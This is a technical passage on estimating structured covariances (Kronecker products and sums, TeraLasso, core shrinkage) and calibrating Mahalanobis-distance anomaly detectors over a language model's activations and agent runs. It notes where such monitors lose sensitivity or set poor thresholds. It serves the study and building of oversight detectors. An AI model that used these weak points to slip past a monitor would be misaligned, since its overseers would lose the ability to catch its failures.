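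They tested the correction on motion-capture recordings of a person fencing. The uncorrected model's predictions became unstable when it used more than one product, even after its negative variances had been removed. The corrected model stayed accurate, but for most of the recording a second product did not improve its predictions.

If a sequence is *stationary*, the covariance between two rows depends only on how far apart they are. Each row factor is then a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along its diagonals. The rearranged matrix needs only one row for each possible lag, so for agent runs of thirty steps it shrinks from 900 rows to 59, and 59 products are always enough. This reduces the computation needed for the fit but helps little with accuracy when there are 4,096 features, because the constraint replaces m² with 2m in the error bound and leaves the much larger d² unchanged. Stationarity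 is also a poor assumption for layers, since the residual stream grows with depth.

Greenewald and Hero (2014), in *Regularized Block Toeplitz Covariance Matrix Estimation via Kronecker Product Expansions*, combined both corrections with shrinkage to detect anomalies. Fourteen radio nodes in a laboratory measured the strength of each other's signals, giving a frame of 182 readings every half second. The anomalies were disturbances caused by people walking through the room. Greenewald and Hero trained the detector on 200 consecutive undisturbed frames and scored windows of ten frames by their Mahalanobis distance. An unrestricted covariance for such a window has 1.66 million free entries. The Kronecker methods with shrinkage performed best, and scoring ten frames together worked better than scoring one. One of these methods, designed for data with extreme values, uses a single product, so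 the experiment is better evidence for Kronecker structure and shrinkage than for extra terms.

A few correlations may not fit the pattern, for example because a sensor failed. *Robust Kronecker Product PCA for Spatio-Temporal Covariance Estimation*, also by Greenewald and Hero (2014), adds a sparse matrix to absorb these exceptions. The algorithm alternates between shrinking the singular values of the Kronecker part and shrinking the entries of the sparse part. It can separate the two parts only if the Kronecker part is not sparse and the sparse part does not have low separation rank.

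They applied it to a single array of 9,335 yeast gene probes measured at 36 times. The feature factors were very inaccurate, but the time factors showed the three cell cycles that biologists expected. On a random subset of 500 probes, the robust version still found the cycles, while ordinary Kronecker PCA obscured them.

### Negative variances and the cost of a score

The Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance with positive variance in every direction. The first term of a least-squares fit never has negative variances, but the later terms can, and cutting the expansion short can leave some in the total. Consider three layers and three uncorrelated features, with these variances in each layer (rows) for each feature (columns):

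```
true variances        first two terms only
19   4   1             17   8  -1
 4  16   4              8   8   8
 1   4  19             -1   8  17
```

The three singular values are 24, 18 and 12. Dropping the smallest gives feature 3 at layer 1 a variance of −1. The penalty instead subtracts 12 from all three singular values, which also leaves two terms but in this case keeps the variance positive, at 1.

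Tsiligkaridis and Hero always obtained positive variances in their simulations, and they state a theorem that guarantees them when n is at least md. The proof requires the terms to be orthogonal and every factor to be positive definite, but two positive definite matrices can never be orthogonal. They also acknowledge in their figure captions that the second factors may not be positive definite.

In *Separable Expansions for Covariance Estimation*, Masak, Sarkar and Panaretos (2020) compute the smallest eigenvalue of the fitted covariance and, if it is negative, add a multiple of the identity to raise it to a small constant ε. This makes the matrix invertible, but the detector then depends on an arbitrary choice of ε. In the example, the repair adds 1 + ε to every variance, so the variance that was −1 becomes ε. With ε = 0.1, the detector gives deviations in that entry ten times the correct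 weight.

Scoring is also harder than for a single product. With three or more terms, there is generally no pair of transformations, one for the rows and one for the features, that whitens the array. Masak and colleagues instead compute Σ⁻¹Y, which appears in the distance formula, by the *conjugate gradient method*. This method improves a guess step by step and only requires multiplying by Σ, one term at a time. To speed it up, they use the inverse of the first term as an approximation to Σ⁻¹, so it takes fewer steps when that term dominates.

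For a 32 × 4,096 array, each term takes about 540 million multiplications per step, roughly as many as the whole score takes under a separable model. Five terms and fifty steps would take 134 billion. That is 250 times as many as the separable score takes, but only about as many as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process 17 tokens.

A sum of two terms is an exception if the first term is positive definite. One change of coordinates for the rows then turns A₁ into the identity and A₂ into a diagonal matrix with entries α_i, and another does the same for the feature factors, with entries β_a. (Antisymmetric factors require complex numbers.) The entries of the transformed array are uncorrelated with variances 1 + α_i β_a, so computing a score takes about as much work as for a separable model, and any negative variances are easy to see. The same method applies to a single product with the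 diagonal correction, since that also has two terms.

### Options for 4,096 features

Computation does not rule out a fit at this size. The rearranged matrix would be as large as the full covariance, but Masak and colleagues avoid forming it. They alternate between two updates on the raw arrays,

B ← (1/n) Σ Yᵢᵀ A Yᵢ and A ← (1/n) Σ Yᵢ B Yᵢᵀ,

rescaling the factors each time and subtracting what earlier terms already explain. These are the flip-flop updates without the inverses. They work for any n, but they give the most weight to features with large variance, where the flip-flop would correct for it. With 200 arrays, each update takes about 107 billion multiplications, and each term needs only as much storage as a separable covariance.

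The shortage of data is more serious. Each unrestricted term has as many parameters as a separable covariance, so three terms would have nearly as many parameters as 200 arrays have numbers. A designer could reduce the features to 256 combinations before fitting, which would leave about 33,000 parameters per term. The error bound would then begin to be informative at about 740 arrays instead of 46,000. But if the combinations are the directions with the most variance, the reduction discards the low-variance directions, which a detector may depend on most. A designer could instead divide the features into sixteen groups of 256 and fit each group separately, much as Greenewald and Hero suggest dividing large video frames into blocks. This keeps every feature but ignores correlations between groups.

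A third option is to keep all the features together and restrict the second term by making B₂ diagonal. The term then adds only about 4,600 parameters and lets each feature have its own pattern of variances across layers, as the two-layer example requires. Scoring still takes little compute because there are only two terms. The correlations between features still come from B₁, which is as hard to estimate as in the separable model and needs the same shrinkage.

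Masak and colleagues choose the number of terms by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and estimating its squared error on the rest. In their simulations, the choice was nearly always close to the best available. A detector's designer would do better to compare the likelihood of held-out acceptable arrays. This likelihood depends on the inverse covariance, so it penalises errors in small variances, which have little effect on squared error.

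## The Kronecker sum proper, for covariance and for its inverse

The Kronecker sum A ⊕ B = A ⊗ I + I ⊗ B, where A describes the rows and B the features, can model either the covariance matrix Σ or the precision matrix Σ⁻¹. These are different models, because the inverse of a Kronecker sum is generally not a Kronecker sum.

### The covariance form

With the factors used before, A = [[5, 5], [5, 6]] for two layers and B = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] for two features, the covariance Σ = A ⊕ B is

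```
 7   1  |  5   0
 1   8  |  0   5
--------+--------
 5   0  |  8   1
 0   5  |  1   9
```

The covariance block between the two layers is 5 times the identity. In general, the covariance block between two different rows i and j is A_ij times the identity, so each feature has covariance A_ij with itself in the other row and zero covariance with every other feature there. Two different features a and b in the same row have covariance B_ab, whatever the row. The entry for feature a in row i has variance A_ii + B_aa.

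Setting these covariances to zero is a strong assumption. Under the separable model with the same factors, feature 1 at layer 1 and feature 2 at layer 2 had covariance 5. If a residual stream carried a correlated pair of features from one layer to the next, that covariance would also be nonzero.

An array with this covariance is the sum of two independent parts:

X = M + L Z₁ + Z₂ Rᵀ,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are separate tables of independent standard normal numbers, A = LLᵀ and B = RRᵀ. The separable model mixes a single table along both axes. Here, one table has only its rows mixed and the other only its columns.

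Rudelson and Zhou (2016), in *Errors-in-variables models with dependent measurements*, interpret the two parts as signal and noise. In their example, the rows are patients and the columns are days. The signal is each patient's blood pressure, which is correlated over time but independent between patients. The noise is a seasonal effect, which is correlated across patients on the same day but independent between days.

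### Estimating the covariance from row and column averages

Assume that the mean is zero. Entry (i, j) of XXᵀ adds up the products of rows i and j over all d features. Each product has expected value A_ij, and when i = j the variances B_aa are added. The same reasoning applies to the columns, so

E[XXᵀ] = dA + tr(B) I and E[XᵀX] = tr(A) I + mB.

The designer estimates the left-hand sides by averaging over the reference arrays. Let S_A be the average of XXᵀ divided by d, let S_B be the average of XᵀX divided by m, and let t be the average variance of all the entries. Solving the two equations and adding the results gives

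Σ̂ = S_A ⊗ I + I ⊗ S_B − t I.

If the designer has to estimate the mean, they compute the averages from deviations around the estimate and divide by n − 1 instead of n. The formula needs no iteration. Greenewald, Zhou and Hero (2017), in *Tensor Graphical Lasso (TeraLasso)*, derive the same expression by projecting the sample covariance onto the closest Kronecker sum in squared error.

The two equations do not determine A and B completely, because adding a constant to every diagonal entry of A and subtracting it from every diagonal entry of B leaves A ⊕ B unchanged. Everything else about the factors is determined, including their off-diagonal entries and the differences between their diagonal entries. Rudelson and Zhou therefore assume that they know the trace of one factor. As an alternative, they mention measuring the same signal twice and subtracting one measurement from the other, which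 leaves only noise, from which B can be estimated. Reference arrays from different prompts do not share a signal, so collecting more of them would not remove this ambiguity.

The Mahalanobis distance depends only on the sum, so a detector does not need to resolve this ambiguity. It matters only for interpreting the two parts separately. Park, Shedden and Zhou (2017), in *Non-separable covariance models for spatio-temporal data, with applications to neural encoding analysis*, interpreted them separately for recordings of seven hawkmoths in flight. Each moth's data formed one array, with a row for each of several hundred wing strokes and 500 torque measurements per stroke. They tried a range of values for the trace and kept the one for which the part correlated over time best predicted the timing of the moth's flight muscles.

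Park and colleagues estimated that that part explained at least 17% to 35% of the variance in timing, depending on the moth, after they had removed the effect of average torque. Ordinary regressions on the raw torque explained 2% to 21%, and less than the new method for every moth. When the timings were shuffled, the new method's figure fell below 5%, so the decomposition captured real structure in these data. But prediction relies on the large variances, so the result is little evidence of how well the model estimates the small ones.

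### Negative variances

The estimate subtracts t, and this can make some variances negative. Take a single 2 × 2 array with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and treat the mean as known to be zero. Then S_A and S_B both have diagonal entries ½ and 0, and t is ¼. The estimated variances are

```
0.75   0.25
0.25  -0.25
```

Greenewald and colleagues state that projecting a valid covariance matrix in this way always gives a valid one, but this example is a counterexample.

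The problem is unavoidable for small reference sets. The eigenvalues of S_A have average t, so the smallest is at most t. If there are fewer independent rows than features, S_B has an eigenvalue of zero, and the smallest variance in Σ̂ is at most t + 0 − t = 0. For 32 × 4,096 arrays, this happens whenever n is below 129. Even above that threshold, if every entry is independent with variance 1, standard results on random matrices imply that the smallest estimated variance stays negative until n reaches about 165. With 200 such arrays, the estimates range from about 0.03 to 3.3, nearly the same range as for the separable model. More arrays are needed if the true variances differ widely, because large variances produce large estimation errors, and even a small error can make the estimate of a small variance negative.

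Park and colleagues have a similar problem with their estimates of A⁻¹ and B⁻¹, and they repair it by raising any eigenvalue below a small positive ε to ε. In practice, they set ε to the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. This repair would change the −0.25 in the covariance above to 0.25. They show that it at most triples the largest error in any direction. The same argument holds for Σ̂, but it limits only the absolute error, not the proportional error. A true variance of 0.01 could still be estimated as many times too large, and the detector would then miss deviations in that direction.

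### How much one array can reveal

Rudelson and Zhou, and also Park and colleagues, prove their results for a single array. One array is enough because it contains many repetitions. Each entry of S_A is an average over d features, and each entry of S_B is an average over m rows.

As with the separable model, strongly correlated repetitions add little information, so the theorems require each part's variance to be spread over many directions. They also require the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance to be bounded.

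Another requirement is sparsity. Park and colleagues estimate the inverse of each factor by predicting every column of the array from the others, with a penalty that favours few predictors. They correct for the other part of the model by subtracting its average variance from the diagonal of the matrix used in the regression. If each column of B⁻¹ has at most s nonzero entries, the relative error in B⁻¹ is of order

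√(s log d / m),

leaving out constants that depend on the variances. For one Llama array and s = 3, this is 0.88, so a single array would be nearly useless for the features. Averaging over 200 independent arrays would reduce it to about 0.06, provided that each of the 4,096 features really did have only two direct partners. The layers are much easier, because there are 4,096 features to average over and only 32 layers to describe.

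### A Kronecker sum for the precision matrix

The other model assumes that the precision matrix is a Kronecker sum, Σ⁻¹ = A ⊕ B. *The Bigraphical Lasso* (Kalaitzis, Lafferty and colleagues, 2013) introduced an estimator for it, known as BiGLasso. Here A and B describe direct links between entries of the array instead of covariances. Two entries are directly linked if they remain correlated once all the other entries are known, in which case the corresponding entry of the precision matrix is nonzero. Under this model, an entry has direct links only to entries in its own row or column.

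A small example has A = B = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]:

```
precision                 covariance × 24
 4  -1  | -1   0           7   2  |  2   1
-1   4  |  0  -1           2   7  |  1   2
--------+--------          -------+-------
-1   0  |  4  -1           2   1  |  7   2
 0  -1  | -1   4           1   2  |  2   7
```

Feature 1 at layer 1 and feature 2 at layer 2 have no direct link, but their correlation is 1/7 because both are linked to the other two entries. The covariance form would make this correlation zero. *The Bigraphical Lasso* justifies omitting the diagonal links as often redundant, since a link between the same feature in two samples is enough to connect the samples.

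The graph is also much sparser than the one for a Kronecker product. In Greenewald and colleagues' example of a 4 × 4 × 2 grid, the sum has 64 links, compared with 184 for the product of the same three graphs.

The Gaussian likelihood of the precision form depends on the data only through S_A and S_B, the same two averaged matrices that determine the estimate in the covariance form. Both fitted models reproduce S_A and S_B exactly, unless the designer adds a penalty or a repair. The covariance form sets the covariances between different features in different rows to zero, while the precision form gives the highest-entropy distribution that matches S_A and S_B, which adds as little further structure as possible.

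Both models therefore miss anything that does not show up in S_A or S_B. One example is the travelling wave described earlier, measured a quarter of a wavelength apart in both directions. Its row and column averages are both multiples of the identity, so either model would treat the four entries as uncorrelated and give the same score to an array that follows the wave and one that breaks it.

### Fitting the precision form

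TeraLasso, the method of Greenewald and colleagues, extends BiGLasso to arrays with any number of axes. For two axes, it minimises

−log det(A ⊕ B) + d tr(S_A A) + m tr(S_B B) + penalty,

where the penalty is proportional to the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries of A and B, and sets many of them to zero. The function is convex in both factors together and has a single minimum in A ⊕ B. Each step of the algorithm has three parts:

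1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A and B, and from them the gradient.
2. Move both factors against the gradient, and shrink their off-diagonal entries toward zero.
3. Shorten the step if A ⊕ B would otherwise lose its positive eigenvalues.

TeraLasso never forms the full matrix. On simulated 75 × 75 arrays, the original BiGLasso algorithm took 1,690 seconds and TeraLasso took 0.04 seconds. For 2,000 × 2,000 arrays, TeraLasso needed about seven minutes. Li, López-García and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Bigraphical Lasso*, also use eigenvalues to avoid BiGLasso's memory demands. Yoon and Kim (2022), in *EiGLasso for Scalable Sparse Kronecker-Sum Inverse Covariance Estimation*, describe earlier methods as limited to a few hundred features and samples, which does not fit the TeraLasso timings. They also point out that the ambiguity between the two diagonals, which the inverse-covariance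 model shares with the covariance form, makes estimation harder.

Without the penalty, a unique estimate exists exactly when S_A and S_B both have inverses. For Llama arrays with an estimated mean, this requires 129 arrays, one fewer than the separable model requires. If S_B has no inverse, the likelihood can grow without limit along directions the data don't cover. The penalty prevents this for any n, as long as every feature varies.

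Accuracy requires more data. Suppose that each row of A has on average a nonzero off-diagonal entries and each row of B has b. The largest error in any direction of the precision matrix is then, leaving out constants, of order

√( (d/m) (1 + a + b) log(md) / n ) for d ≥ m.

If every layer has two links and every feature has ten, this falls below 1 only at about 20,000 Llama arrays. Greenewald and colleagues warn that convergence is slow for arrays much longer along one axis than the others. The minimum n that the theorem requires also grows with the fourth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest variances, so the requirement is hardest to meet when some variances are very small.

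Keeping tokens as a third axis of the array would reduce the number of responses needed. With 1,000 tokens, each response would supply 32,000 rows for estimating the feature factor instead of 32. With two links per token, the same calculation gives about 36 responses instead of 20,000. The designer would have to assume that the features have the same direct links at every token, and would need responses of equal length.

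The best real-data evidence for the precision form comes from wind speeds on a grid of 10 latitudes by 20 longitudes. Greenewald and colleagues fitted three models to 30 summer days from one year and compared each with a regularized inverse covariance from the same days in 50 other years. The relative error was 0.07 for TeraLasso, 0.76 for a maximum-likelihood Kronecker product and 0.90 for a sparse Kronecker product. TeraLasso also told January from June more accurately, but this test used training examples from both months, so it did not test learning from acceptable cases only.

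In simulations with very few arrays, the unpenalised Kronecker sum was more accurate than the maximum-likelihood Kronecker product, even when the data came from a product model. Greenewald and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an error in one factor's eigenvalue multiplies all the eigenvalues of the other factor in a product, but is only added to them in a sum.

### Related precision models

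Some physical processes lead to the square of a Kronecker sum, Σ⁻¹ = (A ⊕ B)². Wang and colleagues derive it from the Poisson equation, which describes heat transfer among other things. On a grid, the equation relates each value to its four neighbours and a source term. In matrix form this is AX + XB = F, known as a Sylvester equation. If F is white noise with variance 1 and both factors are symmetric, the precision matrix of X is

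(A ⊕ B)² = A² ⊗ I + 2 A ⊗ B + I ⊗ B².

The middle term adds the diagonal links that the plain Kronecker sum leaves out. Under this model, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared entries of AY + YB, where Y is the array's deviation from the mean, so it measures how far the array is from satisfying the equation. Wang and colleagues review two estimators for this model, SyGlasso and SG-PALM.

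More recent work explores other structures. *Learning Kronecker-Structured Graphs from Smooth Signals* (2025) estimates graphs based on the Kronecker product and on the strong product, which combines the links of the product with those of the sum. *Matrix Graphical Model Via Joint Estimation of Partial Correlations* (2026) fits a Kronecker product by predicting each column from the others, but its estimate can have negative eigenvalues unless the true graph is sparse enough. *Tensor Covariance Estimation via Kronecker-Structured Sparse Inverse Cholesky* (2026) estimates a triangular matrix L and takes the product of L and its transpose as the precision matrix, which therefore cannot have negative eigenvalues.

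### Scoring with eigenvectors

Both Kronecker-sum models allow fast scoring. Let A have eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let B have eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Applying the Kronecker sum to uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ gives

(A ⊗ I + I ⊗ B)(uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ) = Auᵢ ⊗ vⱼ + uᵢ ⊗ Bvⱼ = (λᵢ + μⱼ)(uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ).

The eigenvectors of the large matrix are therefore the products uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ, and its eigenvalues are the sums λᵢ + μⱼ. The component of Y along uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ is the number uᵢᵀYvⱼ. In the covariance form, λᵢ + μⱼ is the variance in that direction, so the score divides by it:

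D² = Σ (uᵢᵀYvⱼ)² / (λᵢ + μⱼ).

In the precision form, λᵢ + μⱼ is the inverse of the variance, so the score multiplies by it:

D² = Σ (λᵢ + μⱼ)(uᵢᵀYvⱼ)².

This example uses the covariance from the start of this section and the deviation from the separable example, Y = [[2, −2], [−2, 2]]. The smaller eigenvalues are 0.48 for A and 1.38 for B, so the direction that combines them has variance 1.86. The squared component of Y in this direction is 15.1, which contributes 8.14 to the score. The other three directions add a combined 0.21, bringing the score to 8.35. Scoring each entry separately would give 2.0.

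Negative variances are easy to repair in this scheme by raising any sum λᵢ + μⱼ that is too small and leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. Because the repair acts on the sums, the arbitrary split between A and B does not affect the result.

The precision score also has a form that needs no eigenvectors:

D² = tr(YᵀAY) + tr(YBYᵀ).

The first term scores each feature's path through the layers with the same matrix A for every feature, and the second scores each layer's features with the same matrix B for every layer. The detector therefore adds up ordinary quadratic scores for individual columns and rows.

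The models disagree most about which directions have small variance. Suppose that each axis has one direction with variance 10 and one with variance 0.1, and that in the precision form the factors contain the inverses of these numbers. The variances of the combined directions are then

| Row direction and feature direction | Separable covariance | Kronecker-sum covariance | Kronecker-sum precision |
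|---|---|---|---|
| Both have variance 10 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| One has 10, the other 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.099 |
| Both have variance 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In the covariance form, a combined direction has small variance only if both of its parts do, whereas in the precision form one part with small variance is enough. A detector based on the covariance form would therefore be less sensitive to an unusual change between layers in features that vary a lot within each layer.

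For a 32 × 4,096 array, computing all the components uᵢᵀYvⱼ takes about 540 million multiplications, the same as for the separable model. If the precision factor for the features is sparse, with ten links per feature, the trace formula takes about 6 million. The table below compares the four models for arrays of this size.

| Model | Assumption | Free parameters | Usual estimator | Multiplications per score |
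|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable covariance, Σ = A ⊗ B | Features have the same correlations in every row, and rows have the same correlations for every feature | 8.39 million | Maximum likelihood by the flip-flop algorithm | 540 million |
| Sum-of-products covariance with r terms | A few Kronecker products add up to the covariance | About 8.39 million per term | Kronecker PCA | 134 billion for five terms and fifty solver steps |
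| Kronecker-sum covariance, Σ = A ⊕ B | One part is correlated only across rows, and an independent part only across features | 8.39 million | Row and column averages, with repair of negative variances | 540 million |
| Kronecker-sum precision, Σ⁻¹ = A ⊕ B | Entries have direct links only within their row or column | 8.39 million, or far fewer if sparse | Penalised maximum likelihood, such as TeraLasso | 540 million, or about 6 million if sparse |

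## From an estimated covariance to an alarm

The earlier examples mostly treat the covariance as known, but in practice the designer has to estimate it. The distance formula magnifies the estimation errors because it divides by the estimated variances. Suppose two directions both have a true variance of 1, and the estimates are 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates average 1, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33. Underestimating a variance therefore raises scores by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers them, and the alarm threshold has to allow for this.

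### Fitted cases score too low

Suppose we fit an unrestricted covariance to n = 200 Gaussian cases with p = 100 dimensions. Let x̄ be the sample mean and S the sample covariance, with divisor n − 1. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9 across directions, so the detector weights some directions nearly twelve times too heavily.

The scores of the 200 fitted cases do not reveal this. Their sum is

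Σ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄) = tr(S⁻¹ (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)p,

so their average is always p(n − 1)/n = 99.5, whatever the data look like.

For a new acceptable case x, the deviation x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ and is independent of S. The average of S⁻¹ is a standard result on the inverse-Wishart distribution: it equals Σ⁻¹ multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − p − 2). The average score is therefore

p (1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − p − 2) = 100 × 1.005 × 199/98 ≈ 204.

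| Scores in 100 dimensions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True mean and covariance known | 100 | 14 |
| The 200 fitted cases | 99.5 | 10 |
| New acceptable cases | 204 | 41 |

A threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted scores would be about 116, and more than 99% of new acceptable cases would exceed it. Even the highest score a fitted case can have, (n − 1)²/n = 198, is below the average for new cases.

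Halving every score would correct the average but not the extra spread, which makes failures harder to distinguish from normal runs. If a failure shifts the mean enough to add 30 to the true squared distance, a normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 0.91 with the true covariance and 0.82 with the estimated one.

The threshold therefore has to come from cases that the designer did not use for fitting. One option is to leave out each reference case in turn and score it with a covariance fitted to the others. For an unrestricted covariance, this doesn't require 200 separate fits. If a case has squared distance D² under the full fit, its leave-one-out squared distance is

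n²(n − 2) D² / ((n − 1)((n − 1)² − nD²)),

which turns a fitted score of 99.5 into 201.

Separable models have the same bias. Mayrhofer and colleagues show that the squared distances of the arrays used to fit the model always average exactly md, the number of entries in an array. They flag an array when its squared distance exceeds the 97.5% quantile of the chi-square distribution with md degrees of freedom, which is the correct distribution if the data are Gaussian and the covariance is known. For Llama arrays, md is 131,072 and the cutoff is about 132,100. But even with 1,000 reference arrays, the simplified calculation given earlier puts the average squared distance of new acceptable arrays 15% above md, at about 150,000, so the cutoff would flag practically all of them. It would take about 33,000 reference arrays to bring that average within one standard deviation of md.

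### Why a low score can also be a warning

With a known covariance, the squared distance is a sum of p independent squared standard normal variables. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so the total has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). For a Llama array, the mean is 131,072 and the standard deviation is 512, or 0.4% of the mean. So although the probability density is highest at the mean array, nearly all acceptable arrays lie far from it, in a thin surrounding shell.

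A case well inside the shell is therefore unusual too. If every deviation in a Llama array were 10% smaller than normal, the score would fall by 19%, or about 49 standard deviations. An agent run could score too low if the agent stalls. Suppose each of thirty steps normally adds an independent change to the step before. If the agent keeps repeating its first step, every later change is zero, so the run's score averages one-thirtieth of the normal value.

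To catch such cases, the designer can use a *two-sided threshold*, which flags scores that are too high or too low. With 100 dimensions, a known covariance and a false positive rate of 1%, a one-sided threshold flags scores above 135.8, while a two-sided one flags scores below 67.3 or above 140.2. The upper cutoff rises only slightly, so the detector loses little sensitivity to high scores.

When the covariance is estimated, a detector with a two-sided threshold would flag an exact copy of a fitted case as an anomaly. The copy gets the same score as the fitted case, and fitted cases average 99.5 in the example. Only about one in several thousand new acceptable cases would score that low. Deployments that repeat standard prompts could produce many such alarms.

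The thin shell also means that a single score for the whole array can miss a large deviation in one direction. A deviation of 20 standard deviations in one direction adds about 400 to the score, which is less than one standard deviation of the total. If the deviation is confined to one layer and the designer scores each layer separately, the same 400 is more than four standard deviations of that layer's score, because a score over 4,096 features has a standard deviation of 91. The designer can then standardise the layer scores and use the largest as the score for the whole array.

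### Setting the threshold from held-out cases

*Conformal calibration*, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, sets a threshold without assuming that the data are Gaussian or that the covariance is accurate. The designer sets aside k acceptable cases, fits the detector to the others, and scores the k cases. A new case then gets the p-value

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (k + 1).

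The detector flags the case if this value is at most α, the false positive rate the overseer will accept. If the new case is acceptable and the k + 1 scores are *exchangeable* (every ordering is equally likely), the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

With k calibration cases, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(k + 1), so a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases. A two-sided threshold with 0.5% on each side requires at least 199. Even if all 64 successful runs in Naagarajan and Streif's main corpus were used for calibration, leaving none for fitting, the lowest usable rate would be about 1.5%.

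The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 2% is about 14%. With 1,000 cases, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A small calibration set can also make the threshold too high, because one unnoticed failure with a very high score can set it.

Exchangeability fails when deployment differs from the reference set, for instance because users ask new kinds of questions or the agent gets a new tool. It also fails if the designer treats several steps of the same run as independent cases. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it. It does not ensure that most alarms are real, because that also depends on how common failures are.

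Setting cases aside for calibration limits how low the false-alarm rate can go when the reference set is small. A separable fit to Llama arrays needs at least 130 of them, so a reference set of 200 leaves at most 70 for calibration, and the lowest possible rate is 1.4%. *Full conformal* calibration avoids the split. The designer adds each new case separately to the n reference cases, refits the covariance to all n + 1, and ranks the new case's fitted score among the others. The bias of fitted scores does no harm here because it affects all n + 1 cases alike. Fitting and calibration can now both use all 200 arrays, which reduces the lowest possible rate to 0.5%. However, every new case requires a new fit. One round of the flip-flop on 201 Llama arrays takes roughly 250 billion multiplications, about as many as the language model uses to process 30 tokens, and a fit that starts from the previous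 estimate should need few rounds.

### Trading bias against variance

Calibration corrects the threshold but cannot restore the sensitivity lost to a poor covariance estimate. The simplest way to reduce the estimation error is to ignore correlations and keep only the variances. In the example with 200 cases and 100 dimensions, this lowers the average score of new cases from 204 to 101.5. But correlated features tend to deviate together, which widens the spread of the scores. If every pair of features had correlation 0.5, the scores would have a standard deviation of 72, compared with 41 using the full estimated covariance and 14 using the true one.

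Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, described earlier, keeps the correlations. If all true variances are 1, giving the sample covariance and the identity equal weight narrows the range of estimated variances from 0.09–2.9 to 0.54–1.96. If one direction has a true variance of 0.01 and the average is still 1, the same weights give that direction an estimated variance of at least 0.5. Deviations in that direction then count for at most a fiftieth of what they should. The standard method chooses the weights to minimise squared error in the covariance, an error that depends little on such small variances.

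For arrays, the separable fit is a better target than the identity. The core shrinkage estimator of Hoff and colleagues is

Σ̂ = (1 − w)S + wK,

where K is the separable maximum-likelihood estimate. Whitening S with the factors of K leaves a matrix that they call the *core*. It contains the covariance that no single Kronecker product can describe, and it equals the identity if S is exactly separable. The estimator shrinks the core toward the identity.

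Hoff and colleagues estimate w from the data. They assume that the true covariance was drawn from an inverse-Wishart distribution centred on a separable matrix, and they choose its spread to make the observed S most probable. If the true covariance is not separable, w approaches zero as n grows, so the estimate converges to the true covariance. As long as K exists and w is positive, the estimate is invertible even when n is much smaller than p.

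Core shrinkage was tested on simulated 5 × 7 and 13 × 17 arrays, with sample sizes ranging from the array's larger dimension to 1.5 times its number of entries. Each combination of sample size and degree of separability had 200 simulated datasets. Core shrinkage was about as accurate as the separable estimate in small samples and generally as good as or better than both alternatives elsewhere. On average it chose too large a w, which shrank the estimate too far toward separability.

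Their speech experiment is closer to a detector because it uses the inverse covariance. Each recording of one of ten command words was a 99 × 13 array, with 13 numbers describing the sound spectrum at each of 99 times. They fitted a covariance to each word from about 1,960 recordings and assigned 1,000 test recordings to the word with the lowest squared Mahalanobis distance plus log-determinant. Averaged over the ten words, the rates of correct classification were:

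| Covariance estimate | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 32.3% |
| Separable | 46.8% |
| Unrestricted, partly pooled across words | 59.8% |
| Core shrinkage | 62.9% |

The unrestricted estimate did worst even though the recordings outnumbered the 1,287 dimensions. For Gaussian data with this many recordings and dimensions, the formula above implies that new recordings of the correct word would score nearly three times as high as they should.

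Core shrinkage adds little computation for Llama arrays. With 200 reference arrays, S covers only 199 directions, so the correction adds about 26 million multiplications to the 540 million needed for a separable score. But the correction can only add variance in directions where the reference arrays varied. If a direction varies much less than the separable model implies, as with the jumps in feature 1 in the earlier two-feature example, 200 arrays are too few to show this.

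*Covariance estimation for matrix-variate data via fixed-rank core covariance geometry* (Sung, December 2025) proposes a low-rank version. It assumes that the core is a multiple of the identity plus r directions of extra variance, which leaves much less to estimate. The simulations used 16 × 12 and 18 × 8 arrays, with r set to 3 or 5. The number of arrays, n, ranged from an eighth of the number of entries in each array to twice that number. Over 100 repetitions, the new estimator was more accurate than core shrinkage except when there were few arrays and the covariance was nearly separable. Its advantage was largest when there were few arrays and the covariance was far from separable.

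In these simulations, the estimator used the correct r, and error was measured relative to the largest variance, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on small variances. The theory also requires r to exceed m/d + d/m. The simulated arrays meet this condition with r = 3, but Llama arrays need an r of at least 129. Describing the extra directions would then take about 17 million numbers, twice as many as the separable model uses.

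*Tensor Covariance Estimation via Kronecker-Structured Sparse Inverse Cholesky* (August 2026) keeps the separable model but reduces the number of parameters. It orders the features and predicts each one from a small set of its neighbours in that order, then does the same for the rows. With s neighbours per feature, updating the feature factor requires only (s + 1)/m arrays if the mean is known. For Llama arrays and 100 neighbours, that is four arrays instead of 128. With 200 reference arrays, the earlier simplified calculation put the scores of new acceptable arrays at 2.8 times the correct value; with 100 neighbours, it gives about 1.04 times. If the neighbours are badly chosen, the average score is still correct, but the detector misses correlations.

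In simulations with 30 rows and ten arrays, the sparse method had lower error and higher held-out likelihood than six alternatives, including the separable maximum-likelihood estimate. The test favoured the sparse method because the true covariance was separable and based on distances between points, which the method used to choose neighbours.

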